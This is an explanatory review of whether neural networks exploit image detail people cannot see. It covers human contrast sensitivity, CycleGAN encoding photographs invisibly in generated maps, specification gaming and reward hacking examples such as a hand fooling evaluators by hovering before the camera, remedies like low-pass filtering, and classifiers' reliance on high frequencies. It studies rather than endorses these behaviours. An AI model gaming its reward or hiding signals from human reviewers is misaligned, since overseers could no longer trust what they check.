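# Do Neural Networks Hide Optimization Shortcuts in Image Frequencies People Cannot See?

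## Spatial frequency, human vision and what counts as a shortcut

A neural network that makes or classifies images learns through many small adjustments that raise a numerical score. The score stands in for what the designers want, such as correct labels, a faithful translation of a photograph into a map, or pictures that people like. People then check the results, mostly by looking at them. But a network processes an image as a grid of numbers, and changing one pixel by one grey level, which is too faint for a person to notice, can alter what another network computes from the image. Could a system achieve its score through image content that its reviewers cannot see?

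Suppose a company tunes an image generator against an automatic judge. The judge's scores rise for a week, but reviewers who look at a sample find the pictures about as good as before. The higher scores might come from a faint pattern that only the judge responds to, something in plain view that nobody thought to check, or a real improvement too subtle to notice in a quick look. Telling these apart requires some vocabulary from signal processing and some facts about eyesight.

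A *generator* is a network that outputs images. In a generative adversarial network, a second network, the *discriminator*, trains alongside it to tell the generator's images from real ones, and the generator scores well when the discriminator gets this wrong. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict which images people prefer, and developers use its predictions as scores when they tune a generator. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million votes, each a person's choice between two images. In both cases, one network scores another's images, and the scores depend on pixel values rather than on what a person sees at a normal viewing distance.

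### Images as sums of waves

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. A sky that shades slowly from dark to pale has a low spatial frequency, and the weave of a shirt has a high one. In a digital image the unit is cycles per pixel, where one cycle is a full swing from light to dark and back. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so the highest frequency a row or column can hold is 0.5 cycles per pixel, known as the Nyquist frequency. An image 512 pixels wide reaches this limit with 256 pairs of light and dark stripes.

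The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of such waves, running in every direction. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe the transform as a change of basis: the information stays the same, but a list of wave strengths and positions replaces the list of pixel values. For an image I with M columns and N rows, the coefficient of the wave that completes u cycles across the width and v cycles down the height is

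F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) · exp(−2πi(ux/M + vy/N))

Each coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives the position of the crests. The squared magnitudes make up the *power spectrum*. Without the constant term (u = v = 0), and divided by (MN)², they sum to the variance of the pixel values, so the power spectrum shows how an image's variance divides among spatial frequencies. It doesn't include phase, so two images with the same power spectrum can look very different.

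In ordinary photographs, power falls roughly as one over the frequency squared, the relationship that *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) adopts. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter. Photographs have little power at any one frequency near the highest the pixel grid can represent, so a signal added there can be large compared with the original content at that frequency but tiny compared with the whole picture.

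A filter multiplies each coefficient by some factor and transforms the result back into pixels. A low-pass filter keeps slow variation and suppresses fast variation, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Fleet and Jepson work out a simple case, a filter that replaces each pixel's value with half of that value plus a quarter of each of its two neighbours. At a frequency of f cycles per pixel, the factor is (1 + cos 2πf)/2. This equals 1 for uniform brightness, 0.5 at a quarter of a cycle per pixel, and 0 at the Nyquist frequency, so one-pixel stripes vanish while broad shading barely changes. Subtracting the blurred image from the original leaves a high-pass version, with the factor (1 − cos 2πf)/2.

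In *band ablation*, researchers filter out one range of frequencies, run the network or the judge again, and measure the change. The *high band* is the upper part of the spectrum, near the Nyquist frequency. It has no agreed lower limit, so researchers choose a cut-off for each study.

### What people can see

Vision scientists measure the visibility of a striped pattern by its contrast, the difference between its lightest and darkest luminance divided by twice the mean. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, displayed stripes on a cathode-ray screen and raised the contrast until they could barely detect them. That contrast is the threshold, and its reciprocal is the *contrast sensitivity*. Frequency is measured in cycles per degree of visual angle because visibility depends on the angle a pattern covers. A thumb at arm's length covers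 about two degrees. Sensitivity was greatest at 4 cycles per degree and fell rapidly for finer stripes.

Other sources put the peak elsewhere. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) gives 2 to 4 cycles per degree, depending on luminance and other factors, and *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives 4 to 6. Some spread is expected because the curve shifts with viewing conditions. In *castleCSF*, a model fitted to 18 sets of measurements, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) list the size of the pattern, its angle from the point of gaze and the viewer's age among the influences. The steep fall in sensitivity at higher frequencies matters much more here than the exact peak.

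A pattern's frequency in cycles per degree is its frequency in cycles per pixel times the number of pixels in one degree of the visual field. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) explains that 60 pixels per degree matches the detail 20/20 vision resolves, and a recent iPad Pro held at 35 centimetres has 65. The finest pattern a screen at 60 pixels per degree can show is 0.5 × 60 = 30 cycles per degree. Doubling the image's size, so that each pixel becomes a two-by-two block, lowers the same pattern to 15 cycles per degree. Halving the viewing distance has nearly the same effect.

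Galinska, Pogodzinski and Lenssen (2026), in *CSFlow*, state a widely used formula for the sensitivity curve, due to Peter Barten. With their parameters it gives these thresholds for one-pixel stripes on the 60-pixel screen:

| Viewing | Cycles per degree | Contrast needed to detect the stripes |
|---|---|---|
| From twice the distance | 60 | No contrast is enough |
| Normal | 30 | 2.7% |
| Magnified 2 times | 15 | 0.5% |
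| Magnified 12 times | 2.5 (the formula's peak) | 0.14% |

On a display with the common gamma of 2.2, luminance rises as the 2.2 power of the pixel value. If the stripes alternate between grey levels 127 and 129 on a scale of 0 to 255, their contrast on this display is about 1.7%. By the formula, a person viewing the screen normally sees plain grey. When the stripes are magnified to twice their size, their contrast is three times the threshold for seeing them. The file has not changed, and in cycles per pixel the pattern is still at the top of the spectrum.

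High frequency alone does not make a pattern invisible. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk moved a display on rails towards and away from 18 observers to find the point at which each could no longer detect a pattern of nearly full contrast. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, and the best observers reached about 120 pixels per degree. Black and white stripes one pixel wide are therefore easily visible on a screen viewed at 60 pixels per degree. A claim that people cannot see a frequency band is incomplete without the contrast, the screen and the viewing distance.

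The sensitivity curve describes simple patterns on a uniform background, but busy surroundings in a photograph can mask a pattern that would be visible on plain grey. The *castleCSF* paper notes that visual models for real images have to account for masking as well as sensitivity. The two-level stripes that are visible in a magnified patch of sky might still disappear in foliage.

None of these limits applies in the same form to a network, which has no lens and no viewing distance. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* compared language models that accept images with the human contrast sensitivity curve. The models were mostly less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. A hidden signal could sit at high frequencies where a model is more sensitive than people, though the size of that gap depends on the model.

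### Three meanings of "invisible"

People call an image feature invisible in at least three situations, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

The feature may lie below the threshold of sight. Stripes with hard edges are the sum of a smooth wave and fainter waves at three times the frequency, five times, and so on. Campbell and Robson switched a screen back and forth between smooth and hard-edged stripes, and raised the contrast until the viewer could tell them apart. Viewers could do so only when the wave at three times the frequency reached its own threshold. For stripes at 8 cycles per degree, this took about 40 times the contrast at which the stripes themselves first appeared. Below that level, the extra wave was on the screen and measurable by instrument, but even a viewer who knew exactly what to look for could not see it. Attention does not help in such a case, but magnification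 or amplified contrast often does.

A feature can also be visible but unnoticed. A reviewer who has five seconds to check a crowd scene may miss a hand with six fingers, but will see it at once when a colleague points to it. The remedy is more time or a better checklist rather than a frequency filter.

People may also see a feature without recognising it as evidence for the network's answer. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures very well when the positions followed this pattern, but fell to chance when they did not. People could see the positions but did not think to use them, because they sort such pictures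 by shape. The paper also describes a more serious case, a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the scan, and used this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia to make predictions.

A similar problem occurs in image generators. Ban and colleagues found that tuning pushed pictures towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. It is hard to tell from a single picture, even on close inspection, whether the realism is excessive, so they used an automatic judge to compare each output with the untuned model's output for the same prompt.

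### When a signal is a shortcut

A *shortcut* here is a signal that improves the score a network is trained on without achieving what the designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder or changed conditions. Their definition suits classifiers, whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Their examples of shortcut features include both the grass behind a cow and high-frequency patterns almost invisible to people, so the term is not tied to any particular frequency band.

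Specification gaming, the wider phenomenon, is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written while missing its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Such gaming can also occur when the reward comes from human feedback. In another case from the paper, a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, and evaluators who could see the hand clearly mistook this for a grasp.

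*Reward hacking* is specification gaming against a reward. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define it as optimisation of an imperfect proxy that makes performance on the true objective worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns. This definition is practical, but it would exclude a generator that gained reward through a pattern nobody could see, because people would judge its images no worse. A looser definition, which includes such cases, is that the score rises while the intended quality does not.

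To call something a *hidden* shortcut is to make four claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

- *Presence.* The signal is in the image. A power spectrum or a comparison of pixel values can establish this.
- *Dependence.* The trained score relies on the signal. Band ablation is the usual evidence: take the signal out, and the score drops by more than it does after a comparable change elsewhere in the image.
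- *Invisibility.* People do not see it, at a stated contrast and viewing distance, in a stated one of the three senses above.
- *Purpose.* The signal does not serve the intended goal.

CycleGAN, an image-translation system that hid a source photograph inside a plain-looking map, is the best-known candidate. Many others meet only some of the criteria. An odd peak in a generator's spectrum is just a by-product if it has no effect on any score. Garish colours that raise a reward model's score are a shortcut, but people can see them.

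Purpose is the hardest of the four to settle, because it can't be determined by measuring the image. Detail too fine for a radiologist to see might be an accident of one hospital's scanner, or it might be an early sign of disease. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. A network that depended on such a sign of disease would then be doing what its designers wanted.

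## The case that generators hide information: CycleGAN

Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced CycleGAN in 2017. It learns to translate images from one style to another, such as aerial photographs to street maps, without matched pairs of images. Later that year, other researchers found that its maps contained faint encodings of the original photographs, detailed enough for the system to rebuild rooftops that the maps showed as plain grey. This is the best evidence for the view that optimizers exploit what people cannot see.

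### A loss that maps cannot openly satisfy

The system trains two generators together. F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Each style has its own discriminator, one for maps and one for photographs. The discriminators alone would accept a convincing map of the wrong town. To tie each map to its photograph, the designers added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any difference between an image and its copy after a round trip. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, write the generators' objective as follows, averaged over the training images and leaving out a small term that steadies the colours:

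L = L_GAN + λ · (‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁)

L_GAN falls as the generated images fool the discriminators, ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute pixel differences, and λ is usually 10. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes the hope that the map will encode the photograph "semantically", so that a building becomes a building outline and the outline becomes a building again.

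But a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Photographs that differ in roof colour or in the position of trees can all have the same correct map. Suppose x₁ and x₂ differ only in a pattern of dots on one roof, and F gives both the same map m. G then returns one picture for both, and by the triangle inequality

‖G(m) − x₁‖₁ + ‖G(m) − x₂‖₁ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖₁

If F gives both photographs the same map, G's two errors add up to at least the difference between the photographs, however good G is. The loss can fall further only if F gives them different maps. But real maps do not show dots on roofs, and the discriminator penalises maps that look unlike real ones, so the difference between the maps has to be too slight for the discriminator to detect.

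A colour map has plenty of room for a hidden signal. At 256 by 256 pixels, it holds 196,608 numbers. If each could take either of two adjacent levels, those choices would store 24 kilobytes, enough for a compressed version of the photograph. The discriminator would also have difficulty detecting the signal. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) point out in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that it never sees a real and a generated image of the same content, so it has no clean copy for comparison.

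### Dots on a grey roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 passes through the data. They then used it to convert photographs from outside the training set into maps and back. The reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. That area was solid grey in the map, yet the dots reappeared exactly in the reconstruction. The researchers saw the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried, and after training on other datasets.

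When they zoomed in on a patch of a generated map that looked uniform, they found a surprising amount of variation. They amplified it with adaptive histogram equalisation, which stretches the contrast separately in each small region of the image, and did the same to a real map. The generated map had a fine texture that the real one lacked.

A texture on the map could still be an idle by-product, so the next step was to disturb it. Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the map and measured how far the returned photograph moved, averaging over 50 photographs:

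V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, about three of the usual 256 grey levels. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. When the researchers made the noise smoother by increasing its spatial correlation σ, V dropped quickly and stayed near its minimum from σ = 2 upwards.

The comparison of rough with smooth noise is the most telling evidence, because many networks react badly to damaged input of any kind. G tolerated gradual changes in brightness across the image but failed on rapid ones, so it depended on fine detail in particular. Chu and colleagues do not give a cut-off in cycles per pixel. If σ is the width in pixels of a Gaussian blur, noise at σ = 2 has almost no power above 0.2 cycles per pixel, and the content G needed for the roofs and trees was mostly above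 the range covered by that noise.

There is less evidence that the signal is invisible. Chu and colleagues call it "nearly imperceptible" but report no test with viewers at a stated distance. Their judgement is plausible because the variation showed up under magnification and may, like the two-level stripes, be hard to see on a screen at normal distance.

To see how the code works, they also edited a tree onto a grass field in two copies of a photograph, at a different place in each. Each edit changed the map slightly. When they added both changes to the original map, G returned a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts. Scaling either change up or down altered the result roughly in proportion. G is therefore close to linear for small signals, and separate details add together on the map without interfering.

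The code is messy in other respects. The change due to a single tree spread far beyond the tree's position on the map, although G still drew the tree after the researchers masked out the distant pixels. When they added Δ′ to the map of a different place, G did not always draw a tree and sometimes produced artefacts instead. The effect of a faint pattern depends on the map around it, so a simple dictionary of patterns could not decode these maps.

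### Two networks trained on one loss

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause a large change in a network's output. Image classifiers were already known to be vulnerable to such perturbations, and Chu and colleagues showed that G is too. They picked a target photograph x* and an unrelated map y₀, then adjusted the map's pixels by gradient descent to find an altered map y that minimised ‖G(y) − x*‖. A low-amplitude change to virtually any starting map made G produce the target, while the map itself looked unchanged.

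That quantity has the same form as the cycle-consistency loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖. The attack changes the pixels of one map, whereas training changes the weights of F so that it produces a suitable map for every photograph. Chu and colleagues therefore describe training as a continual adversarial attack on G, but one in which G trains on the same loss. A successful attack on a classifier makes it do worse on its own objective. Here it lowers G's loss, because a faint pattern on the map helps G produce the right photograph, and so training makes G more responsive to faint patterns. As evidence that G "cooperates" in this way, they report that the change needed to make G produce a given photograph, y* − y₀, shrank as training went on.

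The shrinkage fits the paper's account but does not prove it. G has to produce detailed photographs from flat maps, and that task alone might make any network amplify small differences. Training G without the cycle loss would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report this control. The paper does note that earlier attacks of this kind on variational autoencoders, another type of generator, needed noticeable changes to the input.

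*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, describes the case as collusion between networks. It presents the case alongside PAIRED, a training scheme in which one network set tasks for two agents. In a robotics trial, that network appeared to tell the agents apart and applied stronger forces to the one whose failure raised the network's reward. Dharna and colleagues conclude from CycleGAN that reward hacking can occur in any system that maximises an objective, not only in reinforcement learning.

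The example does support that, but "collusion" overstates the experimental results. Gradients of a single loss pass through G into F, and training changes both networks in whatever direction lowers that loss. No person took part in the training, so nothing in it favoured signals that people miss. The signal is faint because the discriminator penalises maps with visible oddities, and a signal faint enough to avoid that penalty was also too faint for people to notice. With a weaker discriminator, the dots might have stayed visible.

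### Street scenes, faces and cell nuclei

Bashkirova and colleagues checked whether the effect was limited to CycleGAN by also testing two other translation systems, UNIT and MUNIT. They added an explicit cycle-consistency loss to MUNIT. One task was to turn video game frames into segmentation maps, which show each kind of object in one flat colour. In one example, CycleGAN coloured a car as "building" and "tree", but restored the car perfectly when it translated the map back into a frame.

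Hiding can be measured without access to the signal itself by replacing every pixel of the generated map with the nearest colour in the official palette, which removes faint deviations but leaves the visible map alone. On the game frames, this raised the reconstruction error by 27.4 for CycleGAN, 6.4 for UNIT and 2.5 for MUNIT. The UNIT and MUNIT figures are weak evidence because their standard deviations are larger than the increases. On aerial photographs and maps, the increases were much closer together, at 21.8 for CycleGAN, 19.6 for UNIT and 21.4 for MUNIT, with standard deviations between 5 and 8.

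In the same paper, Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to turn pictures of one computer-rendered actor into pictures of another, with the same background, lighting and viewpoint. Each pose of the first actor has one counterpart in the second, so neither set of pictures holds more information than the other. The reconstructions were still sensitive to faint noise, with a score of 6.5 compared with 1.1 for a version trained to withstand it. The researchers take this as a sign that CycleGAN hides information even in a one-to-one task. This evidence is indirect, because training with noise would make almost any network less sensitive to it.

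Face editing supplies a clearer example. In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) used StarGAN, a face editor trained with cycle consistency, to add glasses to a portrait. The edited face lost its wrinkles and moles, but nearly all of them returned when the researchers used StarGAN to remove the glasses. The edited image had stored these details invisibly, even though a portrait has room to show them. The researchers also ran the editor twice in a row with no change requested. The first output differed from the original, especially in the hair and wrinkles, while the second matched the original almost perfectly.

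Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Focus on Content not Noise* while making training data for microscopy. They wanted CycleGAN to produce realistic images from drawn masks that mark where cell nuclei should be. In a severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, yet the second generator recovered the full mask of many nuclei almost exactly. Again, the image could have shown all of them. An image with missing nuclei still looks like a real microscope image, so the discriminator is unlikely to reject it, and a faint copy of the mask in the image keeps the cycle loss low.

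### Attempts to remove the signal

If the code is stored in fine, faint detail, removing that detail before the second generator converts the image back should destroy the code. *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019) placed an image denoiser between the two generators. The paper translates daytime street scenes to night and reports that the resulting images were better training data for segmentation than those from a standard CycleGAN or two other systems, MUNIT and DRIT.

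Utz and colleagues used a simpler method based on the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that is also used in JPEG. They set the coefficients for the highest 50% of frequencies to zero. Only the cycle loss used the filtered image; the discriminators still received the original. To compare the filter with Porav's method and with added Gaussian noise, they trained a separate network to find nuclei in each set of synthetic images, then tested it on real ones. Hidden information makes such a network less accurate because its training labels are the masks that come back from the round trip, and these mark nuclei that the images do not show.

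The table shows average results over three runs on the more varied of two datasets. Precision is the share of detected nuclei that match a real one, and F1 also accounts for missed nuclei. A loose match needs an overlap score (shared area divided by combined area) of at least 0.5, and a strict match needs at least 0.75.

| CycleGAN version | Precision, loose | F1, loose | Precision, strict | F1, strict |
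|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74.3% | 68.6% | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 94.0% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 67.4% |
| Denoiser | 92.3% | 74.7% | 77.3% | 62.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.7% | 44.5% |

The filter and the denoiser performed about equally on loose matches, but the filter did better on strict ones. Noise gave erratic results, with a standard deviation of 37 points in the loose F1 score. Utz and colleagues inspected the images and found no hiding with the filter, but some with the denoiser, where nuclei that the image had not shown still reappeared. On a second, more uniform dataset, the unmodified CycleGAN reached an F1 of 92.1% on loose matches, and the filter added only two points. Utz and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to less hiding on simpler data.

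The filter blocked the hidden route, so the returned mask now matched the image. The images still differed from their original masks, with some nuclei left out, which is why Utz and colleagues trained on the returned masks.

General-purpose disturbances worked less well for Gao and colleagues. They flipped the edited portrait, changed its colours, or rotated, shifted and rescaled it before the model converted it back, and applied the same operation to the target. The model still hid information. The experiments on maps suggest why. A flip preserves all the fine detail, and G can learn to read it in mirror image. A colour change applied to the whole picture is as smooth as a disturbance can be, and Chu and colleagues had found smooth disturbances nearly harmless.

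Gao and colleagues judged from the pictures that random noise reduced the hiding, but the portraits lost fine detail. Noise also gave the worst Fréchet inception distance of the four disturbances, at 6.06 against 5.15 for colour changes. This score compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. Their numerical measure of hiding, the difference between the first and second outputs when no change is requested, was largest with noise, at 0.122 against 0.059 for colour changes, but it does not separate hidden detail from lost detail.

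Their remedy is to split the network's internal features into frequency bands with a wavelet transform and pass the high bands straight to the last layers of the generator, so it does not have to hide that detail. An additional discriminator checks whether the high bands of the output look realistic. With these changes, the distance fell to 4.04 and the difference measure to 0.021, and the wrinkles stayed on the edited face.

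Chu and colleagues had proposed something similar for maps, a fourth image channel alongside red, green and blue to store whatever the map cannot show. Wu and colleagues built a version of this idea, StegoGAN, for pairs of image styles in which one has content the other lacks, such as maps with place names and satellite images without them. Ordinary CycleGAN can recover the correct town names from a generated satellite image that looks normal. StegoGAN carries this content in a separate internal channel instead of in the generated image, and adds faint noise to the image to disrupt any hidden code. On French maps, 66.1% of its pixels came within two colour levels of the correct map, against 15.1% for CycleGAN. This score reflects how accurate the maps are, including how few place names were wrongly added, and does not directly measure hiding.

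Bashkirova and colleagues tried adding noise during training and adding an extra discriminator, which sees an original and its reconstruction in random order and has to identify the reconstruction. On maps, the rise in error after restoring the palette colours fell from 21.8 to 12.3 with noise and to 7.5 with the extra discriminator. The 7.5 somewhat overstates the benefit of the extra discriminator, because those runs also used a much lower weight on the cycle loss, which put less pressure on the generators to hide information.

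### Whether the optimizer or the objective is to blame

Wu and colleagues argue that when one style has content with no counterpart in the other, hiding that content is the only way to reconstruct it. The inequality for the two roofs leads to the same conclusion. If the output must look like an ordinary map and also determine the photograph, the map has to encode the photograph in a way people cannot see. A more powerful optimizer would reach a lower loss, but only by hiding more information.

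If that argument is right, hiding should disappear when both styles can carry the same information. The results for the rendered actors, the portraits and the nuclei are all evidence against this, but some are weaker than others. For the portraits, StarGAN also trained on many edits that destroy information, such as changes of hair colour, which erase the original shade. It may have learned to hide information from those edits and then done the same with moles. In the microscopy task, half of the training also involved losing information, because a binary mask cannot show the texture of a nucleus. The actors are the cleanest test, but the evidence from them is a single indirect measurement.

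A reasonable reading is that unequal information makes hiding unavoidable at low loss, and that gradient descent sometimes learns to hide information even when it could show it visibly. Drawing a mole that passes the discriminator is hard, and slightly changing pixels that the other generator already responds to may be easier. An experiment could test this by varying the information gap in steps and measuring the hidden signal at each step. Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, raising the share of training maps with motorways from 0 to 65% while none of the satellite images had any, but they counted false motorways in the output instead of measuring the strength of the hidden signal.

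The second generator matters as much to the wider claim about optimizers as the gap in information does. The hidden signal was useful only because the second generator, trained on the same loss, could decode it. A generator whose output is scored by a fixed evaluator isn't trained alongside a network that can learn to do this, so it could gain only from weaknesses the evaluator already has.

### Cycle losses in diffusion and multimodal models

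Researchers still train with cycle losses, now in other kinds of generator. It is still unclear whether these newer systems also hide a signal, because the direct demonstrations come from GANs and the newer systems share only some of the conditions that produced it.

In *Bootstrap Your Generator*, Tewel, Atzmon and colleagues (2026) train an image and video editor based on flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion that turns noise into an image in steps. The editor applies an instruction and then its opposite, and the loss penalises any failure to recover the source. They reason that the second edit cannot restore information that the first needlessly discarded. CycleGAN, however, recovered its source images even from outputs whose roofs looked blank. A frozen text-to-image model takes the place of a discriminator and steers each edit towards a description of the desired result.

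In their ablations, removing this second pressure, the guidance from the frozen model, made the editor return the source almost unchanged. It scored 9.8 for preserving the source and 0.6 for carrying out the edit, while the full system scored 7.6 and 8.3. A visible copy of the source satisfies the cycle loss perfectly, so hiding information helps only when something else forces the picture to change, as the discriminator did in CycleGAN and the frozen model does here. Turning a photograph into a cartoon also loses detail that the return trip has to supply, which gives the editor an incentive to hide that detail in the cartoon. The scores would not reveal a hidden copy, because a vision-language model assigns them based on how the edited pictures look.

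Changing where the loss applies could also move the signal. *C3-UniMM* (2026) compares images after an autoencoder has compressed them into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent representation. The loss still rewards a close match, but a code that achieved this match might be stored in the latent representation and appear weakly, or not at all, in the spectrum of the finished image.

Other systems reward similarity rather than an exact copy. *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) rewards perceptual similarity between a generated and a real image, together with agreement between the prompt and a new caption. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) has a model describe an image in words and generate a new image from the description, then rewards similarity between the two images as measured by CLIP, a network that compares the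 content of images and text. Because these rewards do not penalize every missing roof dot, a model gains less by hiding such details in the middle step. When that step is plain text, it also has no pixels to hide them in, although odd word choices could in principle encode them. However, the network that computes the reward may respond to patterns that people do not see, a risk Chu and colleagues raised about perceptual losses in 2017.

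*UniCorn* (2026) uses the round trip as a test. A model generates an image from a prompt and then answers questions about the image, and a separate judge marks the answers against the prompt. A high score shows that the image kept information from the prompt, but not that people could see it, because the same model made and read the image. A hidden code would be much less likely to improve the score if a model with no shared training answered the questions instead.

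## The case that image classifiers rely on detail people cannot see

An image classifier learns from labelled photographs and, unlike the generators in CycleGAN, has no partner network to decode a hidden signal. If it relies on detail that people cannot see, that detail must already be in the photographs and must help to predict their labels. Three research groups argued in 2019 that ordinary datasets contain such detail, and that classifiers use it, as they use a dog's ears, because it makes their answers more accurate.

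These groups worked with convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image, and mostly used a design called ResNet. Many image models now use transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare them with one another. The 2019 experiments are therefore partly dated, but the main arguments still come from them.

### Cutting a photograph at a radius

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) took the Fourier transform of an image and divided the coefficients with a circle of radius r around zero frequency. The coefficients inside the circle gave a low-frequency image and those outside gave a high-frequency image, which together add up to the original. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. At that size, a radius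 of 12 puts the cut-off at 12 cycles per image, or 0.375 cycles per pixel.

The paper shows eight test pictures, each split at this radius into low-frequency and high-frequency images. A ResNet-18 correctly labelled each original and its high-frequency image, in which a person can barely see anything. It mislabelled the low-frequency image, which looks almost the same as the original.

These eight pictures show that a network can follow the high band when it conflicts with the visible content, but not how often it does, because the researchers selected them. In a larger experiment, an object detector's average precision on 5,000 photographs fell from 35.6% to 27.5% when the researchers removed all frequencies above a radius of 128. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because blurring also makes small objects hard for people to see. But in 1,684 of the photographs, the detector recognised some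 objects better after the blurring, and the researchers could see no reason why.

They ran no tests with human viewers. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, a CIFAR-10 picture is about half a degree wide, so people normally enlarge it. If the high-frequency band is still hard to see in the enlarged picture, low contrast is probably a bigger cause than how fine the detail is.

Wang and colleagues also derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Let x be an image with correct label y, x_l its low-frequency part, and f the classifier. They make two assumptions:

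- **A1.** People perceive only x_l, while the network perceives both parts. A person therefore gives x and x_l the same label, y.
- **A2.** For at least one image, f(x) ≠ f(x_l).

The network is accurate on x if f(x) = y. It is robust on x if it also returns y for every image within a distance ε of x. When ε is larger than the distance from x to the low-frequency image x_l, x_l is one of those images. By A2, the network cannot return y for both x and x_l, so it is either inaccurate or not robust on x.

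The proof is valid but shows little. A network satisfies A2 if it changes its answer on a single blurred picture. No step depends on frequency, so the argument would work equally well if x_l were a slightly brightened copy instead. The proof also concerns only one image, and does not show whether a network must lose accuracy overall to become more robust.

In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers smoothed the filters in a trained network's first layer, which makes the network respond less to fine detail. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. On pictures with adversarial perturbations of up to 3% of the pixel range, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 8.6%. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed pictures, gave 70.7% accuracy on clean pictures and 40.3% on perturbed ones. Suppressing fine detail therefore lowered accuracy on clean pictures more than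 adversarial training did, and gave far less protection against perturbations.

### Does the high band predict the label?

To compare the frequency bands, Wang and colleagues trained networks on one band alone and tested them on the original pictures. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10% accuracy.

| Radius r | Cut-off, cycles per pixel | Accuracy after training on the low band | Accuracy after training on the high band |
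|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 0.375 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The high-band networks faced a harder test than the low-band networks, which may explain why the band above a radius of 8 appears to add almost nothing in a paper about how much networks gain from it. The high-band training pictures had no broad shading, and the researchers had rescaled the faint remainder to the normal pixel range. The complete test pictures added strong low-frequency content that was absent from that training. The change was smaller for the low-band networks, because a slightly blurred picture is close to a complete one.

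The high-band networks labelled between 94% and 99% of their training pictures correctly, but they might have memorised those pictures. In the same paper, a ResNet-18 also learned to fit randomly shuffled labels. To measure how useful the high band is for classification, the researchers would have had to both train and test networks on high-band pictures.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested networks on filtered photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so guessing gives 0.1% accuracy. The networks reached over 50% accuracy on high-pass images in which a person sees almost nothing. The researchers made the content visible in print by subtracting the mean from the pixel values and dividing by the standard deviation, which shows that low contrast had hidden it. Networks also scored over 30% on low-pass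 images that looked like blobs of colour.

The high band can predict the label, but it may not add much to what the low band already predicts. Yin and colleagues gave a network only a low-frequency square of the spectrum, which reached about 0.1 cycles per pixel along each axis and held about 4% of the coefficients. The network classified 70.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.2% for a network given the full spectrum.

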